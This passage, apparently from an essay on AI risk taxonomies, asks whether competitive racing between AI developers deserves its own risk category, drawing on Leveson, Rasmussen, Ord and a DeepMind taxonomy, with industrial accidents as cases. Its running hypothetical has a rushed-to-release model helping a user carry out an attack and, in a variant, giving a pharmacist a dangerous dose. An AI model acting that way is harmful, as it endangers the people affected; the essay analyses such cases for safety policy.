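Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands exploded in 2014 while operators were warming a reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that they and the designers believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Scientists had once shown this to be true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. The protective equipment worked as designed until the pressure burst the reactor. Other Shell sites had already had similar incidents without an explosion. Dutch inspectors, who had limited resources, mainly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

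A list of equipment failures would do little to explain the Moerdijk accident, because the equipment worked as designed. But competition plays no part in Leveson's account of it, so the case supports a category for organizational failure better than one for racing. The same is largely true of the Texas City refinery explosion, another of Leveson's examples. Managers there put short-term profits ahead of safety and discouraged staff from reporting problems, which can happen at a company without close competitors.

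Leveson takes the link to competition from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. He argued that organizations in an aggressive, competitive environment drift towards the limits of safe behaviour as everyone looks for ways to save money and effort. Each decision looks reasonable to the person who makes it, and nobody can see how the decisions add up. Rasmussen thought that because the drift has a direction, people could predict it and perhaps control it.

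Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on the same tradition, citing Leveson's work as an example of the safety engineering they expect to keep AI mistakes from causing severe harm. But Leveson's approach includes control over management and production pressure, and a race could weaken that control.

A difficulty with Leveson's approach is that it gives no natural place to stop tracing causes, since the rival's behavior also has causes, such as its investors and tension between governments. Leveson accepts that the stopping point is a practical choice. It would be sensible to choose it by the test that Hendrycks and colleagues use, which is whether somebody can usefully act on the cause.

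There is also little evidence yet that analysing market pressure prevents accidents. Leveson writes that very few scientific studies compare this kind of hazard analysis with HAZOP, the standard method in the chemical industry. In the comparison Leveson considers the best, an expert team using HAZOP on a fertilizer plant recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. But the flaw concerned the control of a valve, and a method that is better at finding such flaws is not necessarily better at restraining competition.

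### Toby Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord takes a middle position in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People usually sort these risks by their main cause, such as asteroids, pandemics or AI. Ord adds a second list of *existential risk factors*. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls anything that reduces it a "security factor".

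Ord took the idea from global health. Researchers there divide illness and death among diseases such as cancer and heart disease. They also estimate how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease. Governments put a great deal of effort into reducing smoking.

War between great powers is Ord's main example. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the prospect of such a war might eliminate as much as a tenth of it. That would be about 1.7 percentage points, more than he attributes to all natural risks combined. The regulator in the earlier example could treat racing the same way, keeping the total at 12% and noting separately that it would fall to 8% if developers stopped racing. Racing would then have no row of its own, but the note would show that it contributes 4 percentage points,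 four times the 1% from mistakes.

Ord's distinction between risks and risk factors removes the double counting, as long as nobody adds the list of factors to the list of risks. It also shows that calling racing a cause of other risks doesn't make it less important, because a factor can account for more danger than a risk does.

The numbers for different factors still can't be added together. In the shortened evaluation, removing any one of the user, the model's willingness to help, the managers' decision or the rival's launch would have prevented all of the harm, so each has a share of 100% and the four shares total 400%. Likewise, if racing accounts for a third of AI risk and poor management for a quarter, the two together don't necessarily account for seven-twelfths.

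Judging how much racing adds to risk also requires estimating how much danger would remain without a race, which nobody can observe. People may also disagree about whether a factor raises or lowers risk. Ord, for example, counts global economic stagnation as a risk factor, although it might also delay dangerous technology. Similarly, competition between AI developers can reward caution in some markets.

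*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic doubt about this distinction. Its opening post describes a scenario in which a pandemic devastates humanity and a war then destroys civilization. People usually call pandemics risks and war a risk factor, but here the war comes last. The post adds that probability alone can't separate risks from risk factors, since if a race makes disaster more likely, learning of a disaster also makes it more likely that there was a race.

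A reply in the discussion argues that a cause differs from a correlation because someone can manipulate a cause and see the effect follow. What counts as a factor then depends on the problem someone is trying to solve. Someone working on biological weapons policy will treat conflict between great powers as an outside factor, and someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as one. Likewise, competition is an outside factor for an engineer training a model to refuse criminals' requests, but an official negotiating a common testing standard will treat competition as the problem and the crimes as one of its consequences.

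### One case under four rules

The shortened evaluation falls into different categories depending on how a taxonomy sorts risks. The accountability row below uses Critch and Russell's categories and assumes that the attack harmed society as a whole. The last row uses Leveson's three levels. Critch and Krueger's two tiers would similarly separate the race from the harm.

| Sorting rule | Where the case goes | What the rule makes visible | Remedy it suggests |
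|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends harm | Misuse, because only the user meant any harm | The attacker | Vet users, monitor requests and train the model to refuse |
| Available mitigation | Three groups: access controls for the attack, better management for the shortened test, common rules for the race | Which problems the developer can fix alone | Give each problem to somebody able to fix it |
| Accountability | "Worse than expected" or "willful indifference", depending on what the managers foresaw | The managers and what they knew | Records of release decisions, legal liability and protection for staff who object |
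| Causal stage | The attack at level one, the undetected weakness at level two, weak release controls and competition at level three | Conditions that could lead to further harm | A testing rule that managers can't waive, and a minimum standard for every developer |

The first two rules usually give the same answer in Google DeepMind's taxonomy, because Shah and colleagues group risks by mitigation and use bad intent as a guide to which mitigations will work. The rules give different answers here because the case needs remedies from several people, and only one of them meant harm. The mitigation rule, applied strictly, would give racing its own heading, because racing needs an agreement that binds several companies, which is unlike anything an engineer can do to a model.

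The first rule sorts cases by intent, which can hide a cause they share. Suppose the user is instead a pharmacist who asks an innocent question about a dose, and the model gives a dangerous answer that eight weeks of testing would have caught. Nobody intends harm, so the case now counts as a mistake rather than misuse, and vetting the user would not help. The managers' decision and the rival's launch are the same as before. A developer that sorted a hundred incidents by intent might count sixty cases of misuse and forty mistakes without noticing that most of them followed shortened testing.

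For the engineers on duty, however, sorting by intent is probably the most useful of the four, because they need to know immediately whether to block a user or correct a fault. A minimum testing standard for the whole industry could take years to negotiate and would not stop an attack in progress. Sorting by accountability is most useful to a court or regulator, but it leaves out the rival's launch.

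### Who would be responsible for a racing category?

A risk category is more useful if somebody can measure what is in it, and no test of a single model can detect a race. Leveson makes the same point about a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can measure how reliably the valve meets its specification, but can't call it safe without knowing about the rest of the plant. Similarly, Shah and colleagues think that misuse, mistakes and structural risks from AI depend on the wider setting, although examining a model can be enough to assess misalignment.

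Leveson recommends that engineers write down the assumptions a design's safety depends on and then watch for signs that one has stopped being true. An AI developer might assume, for example, that testers will have eight weeks with every new model. If all developers reported their planned and actual testing times, a regulator could also notice if testing shrank across the industry after each major launch. The figures would need careful reading, because automation can shorten a test without making it worse.

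A second problem is that no company can end a race alone. Shah and colleagues warn that if one developer races ahead with no regard for safety, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much". A developer can therefore reasonably doubt that it can manage racing as it manages misuse, but it still controls how it responds to a race. In the example, if the managers had kept to eight weeks and accepted losing some customers, their own model would not have helped with the attack.

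The third problem is that a company may ignore a risk category that has no owner. Leveson argues that managers can control a danger only if they are responsible for it, have the authority to act and can be held accountable. At Texas City, the wide spread of responsibility contributed to the explosion. A company that adds "racing" to its list of risks but assigns it to nobody gains very little, and the entry might even do harm by letting managers blame racing instead of their own decisions. Moving racing to a list of risk factors would not solve this, since factors need owners as much as risks do.

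It would help to divide the problem between companies and government. A named executive at each company could be responsible for making sure that a rival's launch never shortens a safety test. A public authority could be responsible for the race itself and set a minimum standard for every company, but it would need enough staff to check what companies do. At Moerdijk, the government was responsible for oversight, but its inspectors did little more than read the company's documents and make a few spot checks.

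### Is organizational failure different?

A category for organizational failure can also be criticized for double counting. A laboratory where staff are afraid to report faults causes harm only when one of its models leaks, malfunctions or is used by a criminal. Anyone who rejects a racing category only because it double counts should also reject a category for organizational failure.

The practical objections are much weaker, though. An auditor can examine a single company's reporting channels and release decisions, and its board is the obvious body to take responsibility for the risk. The company can also act without its rivals' consent or new institutions, so the main reason Shah and colleagues give for leaving out structural risks does not apply.

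One objection is that a company can't fully separate its culture from the pressure around it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticizes research on high-reliability organizations because most of the organizations studied had safety as their main purpose or close to it. An aircraft carrier's commander can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence in peacetime, but in wartime has to launch aircraft quickly, and safety has to compete with other goals. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accident rates in peace and war, so their argument rests on incentives. It applies fairly directly to AI companies, whose main purpose is to build and sell models.

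NASA's space shuttle programme was under pressure to meet deadlines before both the Challenger disaster and the loss of Columbia in 2003, even though NASA had no close rival. Before Columbia was lost, the agency gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a deadline for the International Space Station, while its managers maintained that safety came first. Much of the pressure came from outside NASA, which had to keep flying to justify its budget to other parts of the government. Dulac and colleagues quote an analysis which found that fears for the programme's survival had gradually eroded vital procedures.

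Leveson, following Rasmussen, concludes that maintaining a good safety culture is a constant struggle because the pressures against it never stop. A developer can therefore repair its culture on its own, but may find it harder to maintain while competitors hurry. Organizational failure thus depends partly on racing, but it is still the developer's responsibility, since companies under the same pressure can respond differently. A board assessing its own organization would at least need to ask whether the company followed its release rules the last time a rival launched first.
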